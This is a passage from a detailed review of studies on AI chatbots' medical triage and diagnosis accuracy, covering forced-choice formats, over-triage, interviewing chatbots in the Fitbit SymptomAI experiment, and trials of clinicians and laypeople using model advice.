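Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, but their results suggest that requiring a letter answer was not enough to cause its failure. When they used the original prompt for the asthma case with test results, the six models they tested chose the emergency room in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health had chosen C in 13 of 16. Both tests required a letter, so the difference probably comes from the product. According to the original study's log, it was running on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini.

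OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, also did much better on the same benchmark. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested it in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies.

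The original prompt also asked for a written explanation. In the published examples, ChatGPT Health's explanations mostly match its choice of C, describing the patient as needing prompt care but not in immediate danger. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy says that ChatGPT Health identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in one asthma scenario and still advised waiting. In these cases, the explanations don't seem to have given better advice than the letter.

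Other models gave mixed results on the original prompts. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma case, even though it had to answer with a letter. It stopped recommending emergency care when the researchers removed the exam-style instructions, the opposite of what happened on their own asthma case. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 7 of the 16 asthma variants and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis variants.

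Most of Claude's errors on ketoacidosis came from the remark by family or friends. Claude chose emergency care in all eight variants without the remark, but in only one of the eight with it. The symptoms and the answer format were the same, so this is good evidence of brittleness, though from one model and a single case. ChatGPT Health was less susceptible to the remark. On vignettes with two acceptable answers, it departed from its usual answer in 13.3% of responses with the remark, compared with 3.3% without it. The remark had no significant effect on under-triage in the clear-cut urgent cases.

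### The original researchers' defence

Ramaswamy and colleagues had already faced the objection about letters during peer review, when a referee suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer in its own words and then sorting its replies into the four categories. They replied that they chose the letters to make scoring reproducible and less subjective. They confirmed that they hadn't tested other prompts, and added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. According to Pulse, a publication for British GPs, OpenAI also objected that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

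The researchers also argued that their error rate was probably a lower bound, because real patients give less complete and less organised information than a vignette. This is plausible for patients who leave out important facts, but the evidence is weak. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 56% of emergencies when it had test results and 47% when it didn't, so the extra clinical information didn't help, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the later study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, patient-style wording didn't reduce accuracy as long as the models still answered with a letter. The original prompt also stopped the model from asking questions, which a real patient could answer.

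### Whether sensitivity to format is brittleness

A model that goes from 25 correct answers out of 25 to none because it has to reply with a letter is brittle in Woods's sense. The clinical facts are the same, and a competent doctor could make the same judgement in either format. This could matter a great deal in a hospital system that automatically sorts patients by the model's letter.

The answer format matters much less for the gap between vignettes and practice, because people at home rarely ask a chatbot for a one-letter answer. A weakness that appears only in that format can lower a test score without harming them. The effect of the family's remark is more concerning, since patients often mention that someone has told them not to worry.

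Participants in the Oxford trial had to convert the chatbot's free-text advice into one of five levels of care themselves. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models for a similar task with only four options, the models disagreed on 11.5% of replies. This step may account for some of the accuracy that Oxford participants lost on disposition, even if they understood the advice and meant to follow it.

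### Care-seeking advice across 22 ChatGPT models

A simpler test of judgement is to give models complete cases that patients wrote themselves. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, used 45 descriptions that people had posted online when deciding whether to seek care. Two doctors had agreed on the right answer for each case: emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The researchers gave each case ten times to 22 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, which had to recommend one of these options.

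The best model, o1-mini from 2024, was right 74% of the time. Overall, 63% of the 9,900 answers were correct, which is less than the 67% a program would have scored by always recommending a non-emergency doctor's visit, the correct answer in 30 of the 45 cases.

Newer models were no more accurate overall. GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 217 of 450 answers wrong (about 52% accuracy), and 216 of those errors were over-triage, or rating a case as more urgent than it was. It almost never recommended self-care when that was the right answer, and it recommended emergency care in roughly 29% of its answers to cases that could wait for an ordinary appointment. The models nearly always recognised emergencies, but the set contained only two emergency cases.

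The models also varied in how consistent they were. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 usually gave the same answer each time it was given a case, but it never correctly recommended self-care. o4-mini-high was the best at recognising self-care cases, with 48% correct, but its advice was right in some runs and wrong in others for 44% of the 45 cases. Two people who typed exactly the same message could therefore get different advice. When the researchers took the least urgent of its ten answers, its accuracy on self-care cases rose to 77%. They warn against using this method at home because it could miss an emergency.

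These results make brittleness and interaction failure less important for disposition than for naming conditions. The models did badly even though the cases were in patients' own words, with only typing errors corrected, and nobody had to question the patient or interpret the reply. Laypeople are also not far behind the models. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found accuracies of 57.8–76.0% for language models and 47.3–62.4% for laypeople, so even a user who followed the model's advice perfectly might gain only a little.

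Kopka, He and Feufel collected their last results in January 2026, and newer models may do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about respiratory problems, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference urgency in 77.3% of responses and under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases. The corresponding figures were 70.7% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 63.3% and 22% for Grok 4.1. The cases differed from Kopka's, so these scores don't measure how much models have improved, but the under-triage shows that excessive caution is not their only problem.

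### Where models draw the line

A model can be good at telling which of two patients is sicker and still score badly if its threshold for sending people to hospital is too low. Weilnhammer and colleagues found this pattern when they gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric vignettes, rewritten as messages that contained all the necessary facts. The chatbots missed 5.5% of emergencies, but 97% of their errors were over-triage. They broadly agreed on which cases were more urgent and differed mainly in where they put the boundaries between the four levels of urgency.

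The researchers then worked out a correction for each chatbot that converted its usual labels into better ones. When they applied these corrections to new messages about the same vignettes, accuracy improved without the chatbots missing more emergencies. Asking for a one-sentence recommendation without the four categories barely changed the general pattern. Overall accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 53.2% when the chatbots chose a letter, so the forced choice was a small part of the problem.

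Instructions can also shift the threshold. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) gave ten models the same 45 patient cases with a prompt based on how experienced people make decisions under uncertainty. Accuracy rose from 13.4% to 29.8% on self-care cases and from 63.3% to 67.6% overall, about what the program that always recommends a doctor would score. A prompt that corrects one model's threshold can evidently make another's worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider how serious a condition was separately from how soon someone needed to be seen. In a single run on the patient-style versions of the original vignettes, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66.7%, well below its score without the instruction.

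Doctors also disagree about where these boundaries lie. When 50 clinicians rated the psychiatric vignettes for Weilnhammer and colleagues, two clinicians who saw the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. They disagreed most about the middle levels, and the chatbots were least accurate on the cases that needed an appointment within a week. Some of the models' apparent poor judgement in these tests therefore reflects uncertainty among doctors about the right answer.

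## Experiments that change how the chatbot runs the conversation

None of the tests so far kept the model fixed and changed only how it talked to real people. Researchers can do this by randomly assigning people to different versions of one model, such as one that answers normally and one instructed to interview the user first. Both versions have the same medical knowledge and work from a layperson's wording, and the two groups of users are similar on average. A large gain from interviewing would therefore point to interaction failure, while little or no gain would point to brittleness.

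A weakness of this design is that an interview could also help a brittle model, because a direct question such as "where is the pain?" tends to get a tidier answer than an invitation to describe the problem. The experiment tests uptake only if the researchers check what users conclude.

### Five versions of one chatbot

Google researchers ran this experiment on a large scale for *SymptomAI*. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people in the US used a research feature in the Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms to a chatbot. They received no payment. The chatbot always ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions with different instructions:

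| Version | How it ran the conversation | Compared with unguided |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Answered as Gemini normally would, but only about health | – |
| Fixed questions | Worked through a set list of standard history questions | Better (p = 0.003) |
| Flexible questions | Covered the same topics, but could rephrase or skip questions | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Free questions, running diagnosis | Chose its own questions and gave its best guess after every reply | Better (p = 0.003) |
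| Free questions, final diagnosis | Chose its own questions and gave a diagnosis only at the end | Better (p = 0.022) |

The standard questions, which medical students learn to ask, cover where the symptoms are, when they started, how bad they are, what makes them better or worse, and whether the patient has other conditions or risk factors. All four interviewing versions could ask at most two questions at a time and were instructed to aim for a diagnosis within about six turns.

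The app asked participants what diagnosis a healthcare professional had given them, and asked again two weeks later if they hadn't seen anyone yet. The model counted as right if that diagnosis was among the first five conditions on its list, a measure called top-5 accuracy. Three family doctors marked 517 conversations. The two versions with standard questions had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.235).

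The researchers report that accuracy was on average 27.57% higher with an interview than without one, but don't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. They show the unguided score only as a bar in a chart. The interviewing versions scored about 75% overall, so the unguided version scored about 59% if the increase is relative, or about 47% if it is in points. The increase is almost certainly in points, because with 517 conversations split between five versions, 59% would be too close to 72% for both free-questioning versions to have beaten the unguided one as clearly as the table shows.

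A gain of almost 28 points from new instructions is hard to explain if the model can't handle the way patients write. The gain also suggests that the model can choose useful questions without a doctor's checklist, which the results with simulated patients had put in doubt. By default, it didn't ask enough useful questions, or didn't get people to answer them.

Giving a running diagnosis didn't seem to do much harm either. Laban and colleagues had found that models often commit to an early answer and stick to it, but the chatbot that guessed a diagnosis after every reply still clearly beat the unguided one.

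### What else the instructions changed

The interviewing versions asked more questions, but their instructions also required them to summarise the user's answers as a medical history before giving a diagnosis, and to list exactly five conditions. The unguided version also had to list possible conditions, but its instructions didn't specify how many or require a summary first.

Both differences could have raised the interviewing versions' scores without any new facts. A summary turns the patient's messages into something like a vignette, which would help a brittle model. This probably accounts for little of the gain, since summarising the conversation barely helped GPT-4 in Johri's experiment with simulated patients. List length is a more serious problem, as it was in the Oxford trial. Some unguided conversations in the Fitbit study never produced a list, so the researchers had to generate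 the missing ones when they later scored all 1,228 conversations with a known diagnosis.

The doctors' own diagnoses help to check this, because the doctors read the same transcripts and always had to name five conditions, whichever version had run the conversation. According to Google's summary of *SymptomAI*, the model scored higher than the doctors in all five groups, so the doctors must have been right less than about 47% of the time on the unguided transcripts. If those transcripts had contained the important facts and the model had merely listed too few conditions, doctors who always named five should have done better than the model, so it is much more likely that the facts were missing.

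This doesn't show how much of the 28 points came from extra facts, because the doctors also did worse than the model on the interviewed transcripts. In a cleaner experiment, the unguided version would also have been told to finish with a summary and five conditions.

Two of the published conversations show the benefits and limits of having the model interview the participant. In one, the participant's first message was just "Fatigue". The model replied with a bulleted list of questions about how long it had lasted, how severe it was and any other symptoms. The participant answered "Headache". After another long list of questions, this time about the headache, the participant wrote that the fatigue had lasted about a year and sometimes interfered with daily life. The model then gave a broad list of possible causes, including anaemia, thyroid disorders, depression and poor sleep. The participant's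 reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune disease of the thyroid.

The researchers don't label this conversation by version, but it was probably unguided, since the other versions were limited to two questions at a time. The model's questions covered the facts it needed, but there were so many at once that the participant ignored most of them. The model then answered anyway, without going back to the skipped questions as a doctor would have.

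In the other conversation, one of the interviewing versions correctly put a urinary tract infection at the top of its list. But the participant had opened with an urgent need to pee, lower abdominal pain and cloudy urine, which are almost enough to make the diagnosis. The next four rounds of questions added that the symptoms had started three days ago and that the pain was 3 out of 10. An interview can't improve accuracy much in cases like this, so the gain must come mostly from people whose first message fits many diagnoses.

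### Doctors reading the same transcripts

The comparison with doctors also bears on whether the model reasons badly from what laypeople write. For each of the 517 conversations, two of the three doctors read the transcript with the model's diagnoses blacked out, and each listed five conditions. The third doctor then ranked these two lists and the model's, which were shown in random order, without knowing who had written which. The model's list ranked first 53.3% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

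The third doctor then learned the diagnosis that the participant had reported and marked whether each list contained it. The model did better than the doctors. The researchers used a paired test, which counts only the conversations where exactly one of the two, model or doctor, was right. The model was right in about 72% of those, which gives an odds ratio of 2.56.

If the model's reasoning broke down on lay descriptions, doctors should have outperformed it, because they have years of practice interpreting patients' imprecise accounts. The model's advantage was also largest when the doctors were neutral or not confident about their own lists, which is where the brittleness explanation would predict the most trouble for the model. When the doctors were confident, they and the model did about equally well.

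The doctors, though, couldn't ask their own questions, look anything up, or see the patient. The model had chosen some of the questions, and a doctor might have asked more useful ones. The researchers think this had only a subtle effect, since the model also beat the doctors on the transcripts that the doctors rated most complete. But that result shows only that the model diagnoses well from a complete transcript, and a doctor might still be better at getting complete information from a patient.

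The researchers also suggest that the model may have an advantage because it has learned how common each illness is and can fall back on the most likely one when the description is vague. That strategy would work well for a top-5 score, but an average over mostly everyday complaints is weak evidence of how well the model would serve someone with an unusual and dangerous condition.

### The gap that remained

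Gemini still did worse with real people than on written cases. Its top five conditions included the right one in 91.5% of 50 vignettes designed for testing symptom checkers, but in 72.6% of the 1,228 Fitbit conversations with a reported diagnosis. (The article's text gives 77.7% for this group, but its tables show that the figure belongs to a separate survey.) Another Gemini model graded these conversations, somewhat more leniently than the doctors did.

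The real conversations averaged 748 words and the vignettes 78, so a text's length is no guide to its usefulness. The remaining gap of 19 points isn't necessarily a failure by either the model or the user. Clinicians write vignettes to have an answer, but a real patient may misremember the diagnosis, the doctor may have got it wrong, or the diagnosis may depend on a test. Accuracy was lowest for hormonal, metabolic and kidney problems, at 60.0%, and highest for mental health, at 89.6%, which is roughly what one would expect if the missing information included blood test results.

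The researchers also had later Gemini models read the saved transcripts and produce new lists, and accuracy improved only slightly. If weak reasoning had been the main obstacle, stronger models should have been much more accurate on the same transcripts. This is useful evidence because most trials with real users can't be rerun on a new model. But it tests only how the newer models interpret a conversation. The old model had asked the questions in the transcripts, and nobody knows what the newer ones would have asked.

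Before launching the Fitbit study, the researchers surveyed 1,509 people who had recently received a diagnosis, asking them to describe their symptoms in a form with preset questions. Gemini's responses to the completed forms included the right diagnosis 77.7% of the time, at least as often as after live conversations. Its accuracy was about the same for people who rated their medical literacy high and low, although it was higher for those with advanced degrees. If lay wording were the main problem, accuracy would probably differ more by medical literacy.

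However, these people already knew their diagnosis when they filled in the form. Someone whose doctor has explained that their headaches are migraines will probably remember to mention sensitivity to light. This hindsight makes a description more useful to the model, and no interview can give it to someone who doesn't yet know what is wrong.

### How far to trust the 28 points

Some Fitbit users also knew their diagnosis before they started, which may have affected the comparison between versions. The standard questions include one about existing medical conditions, so a participant with a flare-up of a long-standing illness could simply name it, and the model would not have to diagnose anything. The unguided version would be less likely to get this information. Getting it still counts as successful elicitation, and a doctor would ask the same question, but repeating a known diagnosis is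 much easier than identifying a new illness.

The chatbot may also have influenced the diagnosis. Participants saw the model's list, and some then went to a doctor. If a patient said an app had suggested a sinus infection, the doctor may have been more inclined to agree.

The 517 conversations are a small, selected part of the study. About 40,000 people enrolled, 13,917 completed a conversation, and only 1,228 of these reported a usable diagnosis from a professional. The people who reported a diagnosis differed little from the rest in age, sex or type of illness. But people who see a doctor within two weeks probably differ in ways that a Fitbit profile doesn't record, such as how worried they are.

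The selection could bias the comparison in either direction. Before the doctors saw the conversations, the researchers used Gemini to remove those that contained too little information for any diagnosis. If more of the removed conversations were unguided, which seems likely, the unguided score is too high and the true benefit of interviewing is larger than measured. But an interview takes patience, and if more people gave up partway through the interviewing versions, those who stayed may have been better at describing their symptoms, and the benefit would be overstated.

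Google also developed the model, ran the study and wrote the instructions for all five versions, including the one that lost. The doctors' blind marking helps guard against bias in the comparison between model and doctors, but it doesn't ensure that the unguided version fairly represents a consumer chatbot. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also now an old and fairly small model. The researchers argue that all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead, but this may be less true of current products.

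### Getting people to answer

An interview works only if the user notices and answers the chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that whether users do this depends a lot on how the chatbot presents the questions. They developed Wayfinding AI, a version of Gemini that asks for context. The same work led to the free-questioning versions in the Fitbit study.

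In the first of three small interview studies, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried a prototype that asked only questions for at least four turns before answering. All ten answered its questions, and eight preferred it to one that answered immediately. In the next study, the chatbot gave a full answer straight away and mixed its questions into the text. Only one participant in ten answered any of them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". Participants still said they liked the long answers.

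Developers face a trade-off because people value a detailed reply to their first message, but the detail makes it easy to miss the questions that would make the next reply more accurate. Models' failure to ask questions may therefore not fully explain interaction failure. If a user ignored the decisive question, the transcript would look like a failure by the user, even if the model had put the question at the end of six paragraphs.

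Sayres and colleagues then moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation. They tested this design with 130 people, who used both Wayfinding AI and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash for their own health questions, in random order and without knowing which was which. Wayfinding AI's first reply included a specific clarifying question in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for the ordinary version, which asked no question of any kind in 90%. When people wanted to know the cause of a symptom, their conversations averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the ordinary version.

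Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, and they found its questions more relevant. But in a direct comparison, they were neutral about which chatbot was easier or more efficient to use and which they would choose next time. If users have no preference, a company has little commercial reason to make its chatbot ask more questions.

The study didn't measure whether anyone got the right answer, and a person can feel well understood by a chatbot that is wrong. Wayfinding AI also had extra training and its own layout, so the study changed more than the conversation and can't separate brittleness from interaction failure the way the Fitbit study can. It is mainly useful for showing how rarely an ordinary 2025 model asked questions and how easily people overlooked the ones it asked.

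Just telling a model to ask more questions may not work. Sayres and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models became less accurate when researchers told them to ask clarifying questions. The instructions in the Fitbit study may have succeeded because they were much more detailed. They limited the number of questions and set a point at which the model had to give its diagnosis.

### From the model's list to the user's decision

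The Fitbit researchers scored the model's list but never asked participants which condition they believed they had, so the study didn't test whether participants accepted the model's suggestions. This omission matters because more than half of the Oxford trial's losses came after the model had named a correct condition. It matters more under the top-5 rule, which credits the model when the reported diagnosis appears anywhere in its first five suggestions. In the 1,228 conversations, the reported diagnosis came first only 43.2% of the time. For another 29% of participants, it ranked second to fifth, so to reach it they would have had to choose it over the model's first suggestion.

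If the Fitbit users had adopted correct answers at the same rate as the Oxford participants, which was at most 49%, the 28-point gain in the model's accuracy would have raised their own accuracy by less than 14 points. That would still be worth having, but users would have missed about half of the benefit.

A German trial from March 2024 measured this last step for decisions about care. Each of the 600 lay participants received one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to see a doctor. Participants chose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's visit and self-care, then saw advice about the case from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks structured questions about symptoms, and chose again.

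Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's advice made no difference, with 54.8% correct before and 54.2% after.

The participants never took part in Ada's structured interview. To keep the comparison controlled, the researchers had obtained the advice in advance and showed everyone a finished results page. ChatGPT had received the patient's full description in a single message, along with a question about how urgent it was. The difference therefore can't be explained by how well each tool drew information out of the participants, which leaves the quality of the advice and whether people took it as possible explanations.

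Participants seem to have followed Ada's advice fairly well. The app chose the right level of care in 19 of the 27 cases, or about 70%. If every participant had copied its advice, their accuracy would have risen by about 17 points, but it rose by 11. So laypeople can make good use of a computer's advice, at least when it comes as a clear recommendation on one page.

The result for ChatGPT is harder to interpret. Perhaps participants ignored good advice, or perhaps the advice was no better than their own judgement, so following it would not have helped. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the ChatGPT models in Kopka's later tests did little better than laypeople. Trust may also have mattered. The Berlin team interviewed 24 people who had used one of the two systems. Some assumed that Ada must be reliable because it was an approved medical device, while some said they didn't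 know where ChatGPT got its information.

### Why these results look better than Oxford's

The Fitbit study and the German trial both found a clear benefit, and the Oxford trial found none. They don't contradict each other, because they compared different things:

| | Oxford trial | Fitbit study | German trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose symptoms | A script | The participant's own | A real patient's written description |
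| Who consulted the system | The participant | The participant | The researchers, in advance |
| What the researchers compared | Chatbot users with people using their usual sources | Interviewing chatbots with an unguided one | The same people before and after advice |
| What they scored | The user's conditions and level of care | The model's five conditions | The user's level of care |

The Fitbit study shows that a chatbot that interviews people is better at naming their condition than one that doesn't. It had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show that people are better off using the interviewing chatbot than searching the web. The unguided version may have been worse than a web search, as the Oxford chatbots seem to have been, and the interviewing versions may only have matched one.

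Real symptoms probably also left more room for interviewing to help. Oxford participants could copy the facts from their script, and their models named a relevant condition in 68.6% of conversations without special instructions. The Fitbit users had to work out what was relevant, and the unguided chatbot was right only about 47% of the time. The Fitbit study was also stricter in one respect, because it accepted only the reported diagnosis. Still, if people reading from a script describe symptoms better than real patients do, the Oxford trial understated how much is lost before the model names a condition.

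The German trial's success with Ada doesn't carry over to chatbots either, because its participants had only one page to read and one decision to make. Oxford participants had to pick a recommendation from a conversation that might contain several, some of them wrong.

None of these studies both had a chatbot interview real patients and measured what the patients then decided. Doing so would test both halves of the interaction explanation. The main bottleneck would be poor elicitation if users' final answers improved as much as the model's list, and poor uptake if only the list improved.

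### Larger trials

A much larger trial in China, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025. Huazhong University of Science and Technology sponsored it. According to Syfrah, a website that reproduces the registry entry, participants used either DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose a written case and decide what care the patient needed. The results do not seem to have been published yet.

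The trial doesn't vary how the chatbot runs the conversation, but unlike the Oxford trial, it could show whether chatbots mislead people. The researchers planned to compare participants' first guesses with their final decisions, so they can count how many started with the right answer and switched to a wrong one after using DeepSeek. They also planned to compare the participants' performance with that of DeepSeek working alone.

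Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, asked 5,000 US adults to assess a written case before and after searching the internet. Searching made their diagnoses slightly more accurate and had no measurable effect on their decisions about care. A chatbot that helped people no more than this would be disappointing, given that the underlying model can name the right condition in most written cases.

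Google is also moving its experiments from volunteers in an app to patients seeking care. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial that builds on the Fitbit experiments and Wayfinding AI.

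## Trained users and systems in clinical use

Doctors using a chatbot should lose fewer of its correct answers than laypeople do, because they know which symptoms matter, can describe them precisely and should recognise the right diagnosis. So if the loss in the Oxford trial came from users' lack of medical knowledge, doctors should avoid most of it.

An early trial suggested that physicians gain little from using a chatbot for diagnosis. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians difficult written cases for *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and their median score was 76%. The other half had only the usual sources and scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

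### Why GPT-4 didn't help the physicians

The physicians had an hour for up to six cases, which were based on real patients and included examination findings and test results. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers in training. For each case, the physicians earned points for listing three possible diagnoses, giving the findings for and against each, and then naming a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

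This result seems to point to a problem with uptake. Nobody had to question a patient, and a physician could paste the whole case into the chat. If GPT-4 gave these physicians answers that would have scored 92% and they still scored 76%, they must have ignored or overruled much of its output.

But GPT-4 may have given the physicians worse answers than it gave in the model-alone test. The researchers had refined the prompt for that test over several rounds, while the physicians had no training in writing prompts. Goh and colleagues suggest that this could explain the gap. If so, part of the loss occurred before the model named the diagnosis, and a model that needs an expert's prompt to do well is arguably brittle. The 22 saved chats that could be analysed show that every physician did use GPT-4. The researchers don't report how often the right diagnosis appeared in those chats, the count that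 made the Oxford trial so informative.

The scoring may also have favoured the model. A program can fill in every box of evidence for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while the physicians spent about nine minutes on each case. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, but the margin of error (0.9 to 4.0) is wide enough that there could be no benefit. The model's score is also uncertain because it comes from three attempts at six cases.

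GPT-4 did help physicians with a different task, deciding what to do for a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five such cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes to each case. Goh's physicians spent no longer on each case with GPT-4 than without it, so they may not have studied its answers very closely.

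### Later trials with larger gains

Three later trials changed how the model's advice reached the user. *From Tool to Teammate*, a direct response to Goh's result, tested a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with a clinician. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 students diagnosed three cases of joint and immune disease. Those with ChatGPT-4o had to enter a standard prompt and the complete case, and to start again if they left anything out. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, were tested on up to ten difficult cases. They read suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance instead of chatting with a model.

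The last column of the table shows the share of the model's lead over unaided users that assisted users recovered. For example, if unaided users score 40%, assisted users 60% and the model 80%, assisted users have recovered half of the model's lead.

| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone | Lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (two workflows) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
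| Bentegeac and colleagues (top three diagnoses) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Roemer and colleagues (top diagnosis) | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% | 115% |

The students recovered the most even though they knew the least medicine. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users need medical knowledge to benefit from a model, and suggests that how they use it matters more.

The student trial also allows a direct estimate of uptake. ChatGPT's first suggestion was right on 73 of 102 occasions, and students reached a wrong diagnosis on only eight of those. They adopted 89% of its correct answers, compared with at most 49% in the Oxford trial. When its first suggestion was wrong, students were still right on 14 of 29 occasions. With these rates, the formula from the first section gives an overall accuracy of 0.716 × 0.89 + 0.284 × 0.48, or about 77%.

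Almost all of ChatGPT's wrong suggestions were for one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. It usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before the age of 16. Before using ChatGPT, 73.5% of the students had the right answer, but afterwards only 52.9% did. Two students kept the right diagnosis after asking ChatGPT about the age limit. The model failed here although it had the complete case, and it misled some of the students. The students outscored the model overall only because many had already solved this case, which it kept getting wrong. The study used only three cases, so a different choice of patients could have reversed that result.

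The nephrology trial is the best test of how readily doctors adopt a model's suggestions, because everyone saw fixed suggestions that didn't depend on their own prompts. Doctors answered each case first, then read GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. When the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, doctors corrected themselves 85 times out of 178 (48%). An answer counted as correct if any of three diagnoses was right, so a doctor who doubted GPT-5 could have listed its suggestion second or third, but more than half of the time they left it out.

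Even 48% may be too high. The doctors in the GPT-5 group got only 25.4% right on their first attempt, compared with 37.2% in the group that never saw suggestions. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, in which case they would have fixed some of those errors without it.

Expertise did seem to protect these doctors against bad advice. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Medical knowledge may therefore help doctors more in rejecting a model's mistakes than in accepting its corrections. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

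### What changed between the trials

Several things changed at once, so these trials can't show which change produced the larger gains. The students used a standard prompt, which removed the problem of poor questions. Both the students and the kidney doctors committed to an answer before seeing the model's, whereas Goh's physicians could consult GPT-4 whenever and however they liked. The models also improved, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and GPT-5.

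The cases probably mattered just as much. Goh's control group already scored 74%, which left little room for the model to improve the result, whereas the control groups in the student and nephrology trials scored below 40%. The kidney doctors without GPT-5 also had no other reference source, so the trial compared GPT-5 users with unaided doctors. But even with the stronger model, doctors did worse than the model alone. Doctors with GPT-5 scored about 20 points below GPT-5 alone, and Goh's physicians scored 16 points below GPT-4.

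The effect of training is harder to assess. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors in Pakistan took a course on using AI before the trial. Bentegeac and colleagues cite its scores, 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, as support for the idea that preparing users makes the tools more effective. The model did help these trained doctors, but both groups had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether the training made the model helpful. Access to GPT-4o also improved performance on written cases in *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, so Goh's result now looks like the exception.

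### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o tool in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its users were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool read the patient's record as the officer typed it and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

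The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. Before adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference was not statistically significant.

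Raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when patients treated with and without a tool are spread differently across clinics. Suppose the tool lowers the treatment failure rate from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.75% at another, which has healthier patients. If the first clinic treats 1,000 patients with the tool and 400 without, and the second treats 400 with it and 1,000 without, then overall 33 of 1,400 patients fail treatment with the tool and only 26 of 1,400 without it, because most of the patients treated with the tool were at the clinic where failure is more common.

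The Kenyan groups were uneven. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the assisted patients but 9% of the others, while another, Pipeline, saw 2% and 13%. Separate estimates for each clinic favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, which fits this explanation. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, and the whole trial had only 196 treatment failures.

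The researchers also checked whether officers followed the advice. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. That is far more than the share in which officers rejected the advice outright, so the panel must often have objected when they followed only part of it.

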